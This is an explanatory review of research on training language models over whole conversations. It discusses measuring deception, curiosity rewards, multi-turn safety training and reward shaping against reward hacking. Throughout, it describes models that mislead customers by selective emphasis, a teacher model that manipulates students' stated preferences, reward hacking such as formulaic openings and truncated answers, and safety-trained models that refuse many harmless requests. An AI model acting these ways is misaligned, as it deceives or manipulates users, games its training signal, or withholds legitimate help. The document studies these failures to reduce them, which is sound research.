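A support agent can mislead a customer without saying anything false. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, give the example of a laptop that is heavier than the customer wants and has a short battery life and no touchscreen. The agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel" when the customer asks about touchscreens, and says the laptop fits easily into a backpack when the customer asks about portability. By the end, the customer believes the laptop is light, lasts all day and has a touchscreen. A language-model judge that checked the replies one at a time found no deception.

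A reward for single replies would not penalise this behaviour, and would strengthen it if it sold laptops. To penalise it, training has to use whole conversations with a simulated user and score what that user believes or can do at the end. Whole conversations also reveal risks that look small in a single turn, because each further turn is another chance of a harmful reply.

### Which reply gets the blame

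Scoring a whole conversation makes it hard to tell which replies earned the score, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a user asks for help with a thriller. The model agrees to play a chemist in its third reply and gives real instructions for making a poison in its fifth. If the conversation gets one bad score, GRPO gives every reply the same negative advantage, so the two harmless opening replies become less likely too. Harmless openings also occur in conversations that end well, so this error shrinks over many attempts, but relying on this means training on more conversations.

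Training each reply only on its own score ignores how earlier replies contribute to later harm. Suppose the model agrees to play a role in its third reply, which makes a harmful fifth reply more likely. Only the fifth is penalized. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with later rewards as well as its own, so the fifth reply's penalty also counts against the third. With PPO, the third reply can get a negative advantage before any harm occurs if the critic's estimate of future reward drops sharply after it.

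A reward for short conversations can also make an agent less safe, because it discourages clarifying questions. For example, a health chatbot might lose 1 point per turn, as the booking agent does, and 20 points for a dangerous answer. A user asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and for one user in 50 that dose is dangerous because of another medicine they take. Asking about other medicines prevents an average loss of 0.4 points but uses a turn, which loses 1 point, so the policy that earns the most reward never asks. The direct answer looks correct and helpful when judged on its own.

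### Counting the buyer's false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues score deception by its effect on the listener. In their main test, one language model plays a seller and another plays a buyer who is deciding whether to view a house. Five facts matter to the buyer, and each is either true or false. The measure, called belief misalignment, is

(dₙ − d₀) / n

where d₀ is the number of facts the buyer has wrong at the start, dₙ the number wrong at the end, and n the number of times the seller speaks. A positive score means that the buyer finished further from the truth.

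In one of their examples, the house is big, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighbourhood, but has no garage or basement. The buyer starts out believing it has all of these features. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs as the conversation goes on.

| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | no | yes | no | yes | |
| Belief at the start | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
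| First update | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Second update | yes | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Third update | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 0 |

The score is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, which fits a seller who told the truth throughout. An earlier measure, deceptive regret, adds up how much the beliefs change in either direction, so it penalises a seller for correcting a buyer's mistakes. The updates changed two, three and one beliefs, giving this honest seller an average of 2, which is high for the task.

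The example also shows how rough the tracking is. After the first reply, the language model recorded that the buyer had stopped believing in the backyard, which the seller had not mentioned. After the second, it recorded that the buyer thought the neighbourhood was noisy, although the seller had called it quiet. The buyer had just said they preferred somewhere less quiet, so the model may have confused this preference with a belief.

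Unlike a potential, belief misalignment does not return to zero when the conversation ends, so using it as a training reward can change which policy is best. But dividing by n lets a seller reduce the penalty for the same deception by prolonging the conversation. Leaving the buyer wrong about two more facts scores 0.5 in a four-turn conversation but only 0.2 in a ten-turn one.

To check belief misalignment against human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5. The conversations came from four tasks, including nutrition advice, raising money for a charity and bargaining over a set of items. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with the human ratings, compared with 0.738 for deceptive regret, 0.672 for the share of replies that a judge called deceptive and 0.609 for the share containing falsehoods. With 60 conversations,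 the margin of error around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment clearly correlates with their ratings, but its lead over deceptive regret is less certain.

The measure did less well in a second check, in which Abdulhai and colleagues told eight models either to lie about the house or to be honest about it. Five of the eight scored as more deceptive when told to be honest. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 with the honest instruction and 0.47 with the instruction to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrides the request to lie, and that models asked for honesty may overcompensate with caveats that confuse the buyer. Both are possible, but a simpler explanation may be that the measure picks up a good deal besides deception in this task.

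When the models were given no instruction about honesty, the effect of ordinary instruction tuning depended on the task. In nutrition advice, it lowered misalignment from 0.44 to 0.13 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the house task, it raised misalignment from 0.37 to 0.49 for the same model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these models mislead people more when misleading helps them succeed, as one would expect from training that rewards helpful-sounding replies without checking what the listener comes to believe. They also note that the untuned models may have been too weak to engage in the sales talk.

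### Training the seller to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a training reward in the house task. They describe the starting model as Llama-3.1-8B in the main text and as Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the appendix. They first trained it to imitate about 9,700 examples, then trained it further with one of several algorithms, including PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO) and KTO, which learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable.

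| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

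PPO cut misalignment to 0.11, 77.6% below the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in performance, but if the averages cover the roughly 2,400 held-out test examples, chance would explain a gap of only about 0.01. The standard deviations for task reward are large, at 0.21 and 0.26, but they measure variation between individual conversations rather than uncertainty in the averages.

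Greater honesty may not have caused the drop in task reward, though. KTO trained on task reward alone also ended at 0.40, below the model it was meant to improve, so something else in the training may have made the sellers less effective. Imitating a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25 without lowering task reward. A team that wanted a more honest seller could reasonably start with imitation and add reinforcement learning only if it needed to reduce misalignment further.

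The size of that further reduction is hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues did not explain how they converted raw scores, which ran from about −1 to 0.5 in the house task, to a scale from 0 to 1. If the conversion was linear, a buyer who ends up as well informed as before scores 0.67. The instruction-tuned seller's 0.49 would then mean that its average buyer moved closer to the truth, and the PPO seller's buyers would have gained about three times as much accuracy per reply as the instruction-tuned seller's buyers. The 77.6% figure would therefore not be the share of lies that training removed.

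The test also used the same measure as the training reward. A seller that found phrases the belief tracker scores as accurate, even if they would mislead a buyer, would score as well as an honest one. The human ratings cannot rule this out, because people rated conversations from a range of existing models, before any model had been trained to score well on the tracker. A stronger test would have people rate the trained seller's conversations, or at least apply the other measures to them.

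### A reward for getting to know the user

The curiosity reward of Wan and colleagues concerns the model's information about the user, whereas belief misalignment concerns the user's knowledge of the world. They built the reward from the invariance theorem, so their experiment also tests that theorem on language models. In their main task, a language model teaches a topic to a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities but does not always say so. The base reward comes at the end, from a reward model that scores the quality of the lesson without accounting for the student's preference.

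After every turn, a second language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability p that the student is of the correct type. This model stays fixed during training. Wan and colleagues turned its estimates into several kinds of reward:

- the change in p since the previous turn, which they class as potential-based
- the change in log p, which they class the same way
- the level of p on every turn, minus the ½ that a guess would achieve
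- the certainty of the estimate, whether or not it is correct
- the information gained, meaning how far the whole estimate moved in any direction

Whether the teacher is rewarded for a change or a level affects how long the lesson lasts. If the teacher asks about the student's preferences at once and p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a reward for the change gives 0.4 on that turn and nothing afterwards. A reward for the level gives 0.4 on every turn, or 4 over ten turns. As the theory predicts, the teacher trained on the level of p learned to prolong its lessons, while the teacher trained on changes in log p did not, because extra turns added no reward.

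Wan and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare pairs of lessons. The table gives each teacher's win rate against one trained without a curiosity reward.

| Curiosity reward | Adapts to the student | Quality of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Change in p | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Change in log p | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| Level of p | 63.0% | 40.5% |
| Information gained | 74.0% | 33.0% |
| Certainty | 48.3% | 64.8% |

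Most curiosity rewards made the teacher adapt better. With the two potential-based rewards, nearly all of the improvement came from students who liked stories. For example, the teacher trained on changes in p won 94% of the comparisons for those students and 56.5% for the hands-on ones. The reward for information gained helped more with hands-on students. Its teacher won 81.5% of the comparisons for them and 66.5% for students who liked stories.

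The reward for certainty made the teacher favour one type of student. A teacher can increase certainty by learning what the student is like or by making the student look like one type, because the reward does not depend on whether the teacher's belief about the student is correct. In one lesson the student asks for stories and games, and the teacher answers, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too." It then proposes a playdough model of the circulatory system, and the student soon agrees that practical work is best. This teacher won 96% of comparisons for hands-on students and 0.5% for the others. Wan and colleagues call this controlling behaviour, and it resembles the manipulation that other models have learned from user feedback.

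The quality judge preferred the controlling teacher's lessons to the ordinary ones 64.8% of the time, and 65.5% of the time for students who had wanted stories. Its instructions covered clarity, enthusiasm and active participation, but not the student's preference. A designer who considered only the quality scores would therefore have chosen the controlling teacher, the only one that ignored the preferences of half its students.

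Wan and colleagues also designed a harder task, in which the model recommends exercise to people with 20 attributes, five of which determine the right advice. They report a result for a scripted agent, which asks a fixed series of questions and succeeds 88% of the time. This shows that the task is solvable, but the evidence that the curiosity reward works comes from the lessons.

### Why the same optimum gave different teachers

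Under the invariance theorem, neither potential-based reward should change the best policy. But in quality comparisons with the ordinary teacher, the teacher trained on changes in p won 40.3% of the time, and the one trained on changes in log p won 57.5%. The log p teacher won 63.8% of direct comparisons with the p teacher.

Part of the explanation is that the guarantee did not strictly apply. The rewards as Wan and colleagues define them do not reset the potential to zero when the lesson ends, so the teacher keeps a bonus for having identified the student. Wan and colleagues multiplied the curiosity reward by 9, which means a teacher that starts with an even guess and ends up certain keeps 4.5 points. With this auxiliary reward, the teacher can earn more in total by giving up some quality.

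The improvement in adaptation is also evidence that the shaping term changed the best policy. The base reward ignores the student's type, so a shaping term that left the best policy unchanged would probably have brought no lasting gain in adaptation.

The two versions also differ in which moments they reward most. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its logarithm grows by 1.61, and when p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the logarithm grows by only 0.59. The plain version gives a bonus of 0.4 in both cases. The log version therefore gives the largest bonuses for correcting a confident mistake and small ones for making a good guess slightly better, which may leave the teacher more time to teach. Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

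Even with identical optima, the trained teachers could have differed, because no run reaches the optimum and the shaping affects where it stops. Wan and colleagues also selected among the saved versions from each run, keeping those with the highest curiosity rewards and then choosing the one with the best quality. The comparison therefore covers only a few selected models, and chance differences between runs may explain some of the gap. The quality test also favoured the ordinary teacher, whose only reward came from a model trained on preferences collected with the same instructions as the test. The result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees little about the trained models once a designer drops the reset, stops training early and selects among the results.

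### Single-reply training in longer conversations

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two kinds of training on harmful requests. It uses small Qwen models that process images as well as text. The test conversations have up to ten turns, and many start innocently and become harmful later. A judge rates every reply from −3 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. To pass, a conversation must average at least 2.8 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness, so one seriously unsafe reply is enough to fail even a ten-turn conversation.

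| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Passes on safety | Passes on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Single replies, supervised | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| Single replies, supervised then reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| Whole conversations, supervised | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Whole conversations, supervised then reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 70.2% |

Both scores fell after reinforcement learning on single replies and rose after reinforcement learning on whole conversations. Training on conversations also did not weaken the model on isolated requests. The 7-billion-parameter version passed 87.9% of single-turn safety tests, more than any model trained on single replies. One of those models, trained with a method called TIS, passed 82.5% of the single-turn tests but only 36.7% of the longer ones. The two tests use different prompts and pass marks, so this drop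 overstates the effect of length alone. The comparison in the table does not have this problem.

Hu and colleagues trained against a language model they call a tutor, which reads the model's latest reply, scores it and writes the next attack to suit. The score for each turn combines safety, usefulness and faithfulness into a number between 0 and 1. The reward for the conversation is then

R = λ · (worst turn) + (1 − λ) · (average turn)

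where λ sets how much the worst turn counts. Take one conversation with five turns worth 0.8 each, and another with four turns worth 1 and a final turn worth 0. Both average 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the first has a reward of 0.8 and the second only 0.4. This applies the minimum rule for combining safety and helpfulness to the turns of a conversation, softened by the average so that the other turns still matter.

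Removing the worst-turn term from the reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's safety pass rate from 55.5% to 51.1%, and replacing the tutor's adaptive attacks with fixed ones had the same effect. Leaving out the supervised stage, which trained the model on good example conversations, lowered the rate to 24.5%, so the form of the reward helped far less than the examples did. Hu and colleagues also tested the finished model on SafeMT, a separate benchmark of conversations with images, and its safety score rose from 42.3 to 67.0.

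### Weighting the turns where the model wavers

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, put the weight somewhere else, on turns where the model is sometimes safe and sometimes not. They had language models play an attack planner, an attacker and a responder to produce 11,270 conversations with images, and used 7,000 of them for reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each conversation, and a judge scores every reply. For each turn t they compute

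Uₜ = variance of the safety scores · exp(−average safety score)

and give the turn a weight αₜ in proportion to exp(Uₜ). The reward is the weighted sum of safety plus 0.1 times helpfulness over the turns.

How much these weights matter depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a conversation has four turns, and three are always safe but the other is unsafe in half of the attempts. If scores run from 0 to 1, the unstable turn gets 28% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting. If scores run from 0 to 10, an unstable turn that is safe in one attempt out of eight would get 88%, while one that is safe in seven out of eight would get barely more than 25%.

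A turn that is unsafe in every attempt has no variance in its safety scores and so gets no extra weight, although Zhu and colleagues write that the exponential term handles this case. More weight would not help much, because equal safety scores cancel when GRPO subtracts the average of the attempts. To give the model some safe attempts to learn from, Zhu and colleagues first trained it on 500 examples, most of them refusals with an explanation. Without this stage, reinforcement learning brought only modest gains, and the model often answered requests it had recognised as harmful.

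The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight-turn SafeMT conversations. The win rates compare each version with the original model, whose win rate is 50% by definition.

| Weighting of turns | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| Equal | 27.4% | 53.5% | 29.5% |
| Least safe turn | 52.0% | 52.6% | 10.4% |
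| By variance | 63.2% | 58.2% | 28.1% |

Zhu and colleagues prefer the variance weights because they give the best balance. But these weights reduced successful attacks barely more than equal weights did. A model trained with a reward focused on the least safe turn allowed about a third as many successful attacks and was still slightly more helpful than the original model. That reward looks like the better choice for a product in which one bad reply does serious damage.

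The advantage in helpfulness is also puzzling. The model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 63.2% to 26.7% when the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 1, although a higher weight should make the model more helpful. The win rate was 26.2% at a weight of 10 and 20.8% with no reward for helpfulness. Zhu and colleagues argue that too much emphasis on helpfulness disrupts the model's habit of refusing first and then explaining. But the versions with equal turn weights or a heavier helpfulness weight all had similar win rates, and only the chosen settings did much better. Repeated training runs would show whether the variance weights caused this or whether one run did well by chance.

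### Rewarding a stated decision

Every reward so far needs a judge to read the replies. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule instead. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then either "comply" or "refuse". The researchers know which word is correct because they built each training conversation from either a harmful or a harmless starting request. The reward is 1 if the model writes the correct word on the final turn and follows it with a reply, and 0 otherwise.

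The idea comes from earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with "I'm sorry" goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to help. Attackers exploit this by steering the conversation until a cooperative opening seems natural. Ma and colleagues use those first tokens for the model's decision on whether to refuse. When they forced an untrained model to write "refuse", every reply that followed was safe, so rewarding the word also changes the reply.

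They compared this rule with a version that uses a harmfulness classifier as the judge and allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely. Half of the training conversations were harmless. The table shows the average share of safe replies across five tests, then the share on one of those tests, which consists of human-written attacks. XSB, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

| Model | Safe, all tests | Safe, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
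|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 8B, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B, classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 8B, rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 8B, classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The rule did about as well as the classifier, which is a strong result for a reward computed without a model. But on XSB, both models trained with the rule refused more than half of the harmless requests, and the Qwen model's over-refusal more than tripled on both tests. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of helpfulness as modest. The reward treats a wrong refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, so the balance between refusing and answering depends on the mix of training conversations. Adding more harmless conversations reduced over-refusal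 only slightly.

Even this simple reward could be hacked. Without the condition that a reply must follow, the model could write "refuse" and stop. A subtler problem arose when the only length limit was on the whole conversation. The model used up the limit on long answers to the easy early turns, so its answer to the difficult final turn was cut short or missing. A separate limit for each reply prevented this.

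Spreading the reward over all turns, instead of giving it only for the last, produced the lowest over-refusal but reduced safety. Most early turns in an attack are harmless, so rewarding each of them mainly teaches the model to comply. This fits the results of Hu and colleagues, who score every turn but give extra weight to the worst one.

The decision line mattered more for safety than the written assessment before it. Without the decision line, safety fell on every test, and the model did worse than the original Llama on human-written attacks. Without the written assessment, safety fell much less, but the model refused more harmless requests. The method suits problems where a whole conversation has a known label, which deception lacks because whether a reply misleads depends on what the particular listener already believes.

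### Simulated people and real ones

The buyers, students and most of the attackers in these experiments are language models, which differ from people in ways that affect the results. The buyer in the house task has no reason to suspect the seller, whereas people know that sellers exaggerate. The same sales talk would change fewer of a more sceptical buyer's beliefs and so receive a lower misalignment score. People also draw conclusions that the five separate facts don't cover. Abdulhai and colleagues mention a buyer who hears, truthfully, that a house has many bathrooms, assumes it also has many bedrooms, and travels to see a house that does not suit them.

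The 20 people who rated deception read conversations they had not taken part in. They were not trying to buy a house, and nobody measured what they came to believe. Their ratings show that belief misalignment agrees fairly well with how deceptive a conversation seems to an onlooker, but someone who is successfully deceived doesn't notice it and so can judge the same conversation very differently. To test whether the trained seller misleads people less, researchers could have volunteers talk to both sellers, ask them about the house before and after, and compare their answers with the facts.

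The simulated students have a similar weakness. Each has one of two fixed preferences and responds enthusiastically to almost every suggestion. When the controlling teacher pushed practical work on a student who had asked for stories, the student said, "I learn best when I can actually do things." A real pupil might have gone quiet or stopped paying attention. The students also say how much they are learning, which the judge cannot check. Neither comparison measures whether anyone would know more about the circulatory system after the lesson.

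There is some direct evidence of the gap for attacks. The Llama model that Ma and colleagues trained with their rule gave safe replies in 96.6% to 99.5% of the tests on four collections of conversations, but in 58.5% on the collection written by human attackers. Even that collection may understate what people can do, because the test replays the attackers' messages unchanged, while an attacker facing this model would read its refusals and try something else. The tutor in Hu and colleagues' training adapts, but only with tactics that a language model generates.

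Language-model judges are more reliable for ranking methods than for estimating how often a model is unsafe. Ma and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on the same replies and found only moderate agreement, with many individual cases in dispute, yet their models came out ahead under all six judges they tried. To estimate how many of its users will receive a harmful reply, a company would need people to check a sample of real conversations that reflects what users ask for. Half of the conversations in Ma and colleagues' training data were attacks, a far higher share than an ordinary service is likely to see. On an ordinary service, over-refusal would therefore affect many more people than the gain in safety would protect from a harmful reply.

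## Experiments that cap or rescale the reward to limit reward hacking

The longer a policy trains against a reward model, the more the model's errors matter. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give an example from a chatbot that had trained for too long. When a user asked how the price of a Caribbean holiday compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas, the chatbot praised the beaches, snorkelling and golf but never compared the prices. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by changing the reward the policy receives for a high score, without changing the reward model.

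### Rising scores and falling quality

The usual sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found this in a counselling chatbot. They trained a Qwen model using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences, and tested it on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations. The reward rose steadily over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. One such reply is harmless, but a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect the repetition. Training on several turns, with the chatbot's earlier replies included in the reward model's input, led to the same decline.

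Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on most of its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained GPT-3 policies on the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With reinforcement learning it followed the curve R = d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline began later. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

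The gold score does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with small Qwen and Llama policies and a KL penalty. The gold scores levelled off and barely declined, which the researchers attribute to the penalty. The proxy reward kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of its total gain had no matching gain in the gold score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that an imperfect proxy can produce several shapes of curve, including steady improvement.

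### A sigmoid of the lead over a reference reply

Fu and colleagues propose two principles for the reward used in training. It should have an upper and a lower limit, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off. The second principle rests on their finding that low scores are relatively safe to improve, while the highest scores are the most open to hacking. Their method, Preference as Reward, satisfies both:

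r_RL = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's reply, r_ref is its score for a reference model's reply to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid. The result is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the policy's reply to the reference reply, as in the training of reward models. Fu and colleagues averaged the result over ten reference replies per prompt, but using one worked about as well.

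| Lead over the reference reply (r − r_ref) | Reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so early leads are close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. At a lead of 6, one more point adds less than a hundredth of the reward it added at the start. The KL penalty does not shrink in the same way, so at some stage the penalty for moving further from the reference model exceeds the added reward. Without the sigmoid, each extra point adds 1 to the reward, whatever the lead.

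Large rewards also make it harder to train PPO's critic, which learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the actual return. An estimate that is off by 10 points adds 100 times as much to this loss as one that is off by 1, so a few extreme replies can dominate the critic's training. Bad estimates then produce bad advantages, and the policy changes too much. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with the sigmoid. They also prove that the variance of the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)², but with their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, which rules out very little. The simpler fact that a reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25 supports their argument better.

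### The comparison on one small model

Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with seven other remedies by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. The reward model picked the preferred reply in about 70% of test pairs. Each policy was trained for one pass through roughly 33,000 examples. A language-model judge then compared it with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer replies. A win rate of 50% means the policy did as well as the starting model. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

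| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Standardised by the running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Averaged reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

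"Averaged reward models" means a single model made by averaging the weights of five. Two other changes to the reward model also ended at 0.0%. One was meant to remove its preference for long replies, and the other regularised its training.

Clipping failed to stop reward hacking because its cap depends on the running mean. The cap rises with the policy's scores, so the policy can keep increasing its reward. A fixed ceiling of 5 points did reduce hacking in a separate test. The log of the sigmoid levels off at the top but has no lower limit, so it meets only part of the first principle.

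Min-max scaling divides each reward by the range of scores seen so far. It keeps rewards between 0 and 1 but does not level off. It came within 4 points of the sigmoid, so most of the benefit in the first pass through the data may come from keeping rewards small. The sigmoid's curve seems to matter more in a second pass, where win rates fell with min-max scaling and with averaged reward models but held steady with the sigmoid.

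The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% also depends on when the models were tested. Unshaped training had already collapsed by then, and a team that tested its model during training would have stopped sooner. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the win rate of the best saved version. Its main advantage is a longer period during which training can be stopped with a good model, and the reward levels off roughly when that period begins.

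With the sigmoid, the policy can still enter the range where the reward model is unreliable. The sigmoid's probabilities matched the judge's win rates fairly well up to about 0.8, and less well above that. A lead of only 1.4 points reaches 0.8, and the policy can still gain another 0.2 by going further.

### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then trained four models on part of the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. With PPO and the unshaped reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate against its starting model fell to zero, and Llama 3.1 8B's also collapsed. With the sigmoid, Gemma2-9B remained stable and Llama stayed above 60%. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. With A2C, an older algorithm that also uses a critic, the smaller Gemma model ended with a win rate of 40% without the sigmoid and about 74% with it, but Llama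 was stable either way.

The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. The Llama model's win rate ended near 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without, and it was falling in both cases. The Qwen model did slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from a steadier critic.

GRPO's normalization probably contributes too. If three replies to a prompt score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, their sigmoid rewards differ by less than 0.006. Normalization rescales these rewards to advantages of about −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0, compared with −1.2, 0 and 1.2 for the unshaped scores, so the sigmoid's flattening hardly reduces the incentive to raise the score.

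An outside test under GRPO also found a small gain from the sigmoid. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, used it as one of several baselines for their own method, which replaces replies that would push the policy in an unusual direction. With the sigmoid, a judge's average score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.835 to 0.849 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for a 4-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, the sigmoid lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for the smaller model and raised it by 0.2 for the larger. The mathematics rewards had only two values, and GRPO's usual normalization gives such rewards the same advantages with or without a sigmoid. The differences in mathematics are therefore probably due to chance, and the gains on HH-RLHF are not much larger.

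Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, often did as well as the sigmoid or better. For Llama under GRPO, the comparison figure for DPO was 74%. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods also get worse when the trained model moves far from the starting model.

Two members of Fu's own team checked the judge on 200 comparisons. One preferred the sigmoid-trained policy's reply 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, but they agreed with the judge on only about three-quarters of the individual comparisons. The check covered a sigmoid-trained policy, so it doesn't show how well the judge rates text from a policy that has learned to hack the reward.

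### Subtracting the score of baseline replies

An earlier method used the reference replies without the sigmoid. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, had the starting model write up to five replies to each prompt and subtracted their average score:

r_RL = r − average of r_base

A reply that scores 4 on an easy prompt where the baseline replies average 3.5 now gets a reward of 0.5. A reply that scores 2 on a difficult prompt where the baseline replies average −1 gets a reward of 3.

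The subtracted amount is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so, like the −φ(s₀) left over from potential-based shaping, it leaves the best policy unchanged and has no effect under GRPO. It can only help by making learning easier with algorithms such as PPO. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the result by a factor meant to restore the rewards' original scale. That factor changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

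With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared replies to about 100 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged the replies, and people settled the cases where its judgments were inconsistent or tied. The contrastive reward won 32% of the comparisons with ordinary PPO, lost 15% and tied the rest. In a separate test of disguised harmful questions, the average attack success rate against a Mistral model fell from 47.2% to 11.6% after ordinary PPO and to 4.3% with contrastive rewards. This test is the most direct evidence on harmful replies for any rescaling method described here, though it covers only one small model and one set of attacks.

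### Removing the part of the reward that encourages hacking

Suppose a reward model gives a useful answer 2 points and a needless refusal 3 points, 2 of them for cautious phrases. Any rescaling that preserves the order still ranks the refusal higher. Removing the points for cautious phrases puts the useful answer ahead, 2 to 1.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, automate this kind of correction for a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. They train a network to tell its replies from those of the model it started as, and the network's score serves as an estimate of the reward that caused the change. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, then divides the score into parts that add up. Features that contribute unusually much to the scores of known hacked replies go into R_hack, and the others into R_clean.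 Beigi and colleagues retrain the model in one of three ways:

- drop the hacking part and maximise R_clean
- penalise it, by maximising R_clean − η·R_hack
- constrain it, by maximising R_clean while keeping the average R_hack below a limit

Supervised training on the model's own cleanest replies achieved most of the improvement with about half the compute. The table compares the reinforcement learning versions with simpler methods. The first column shows the gap between the proxy and a gold reward model, and the other two show refusal rates in a separate test of excessive caution.

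| Method | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clipped reward | 1.48 | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| Hacking part dropped | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Hacking part penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Hacking part constrained | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

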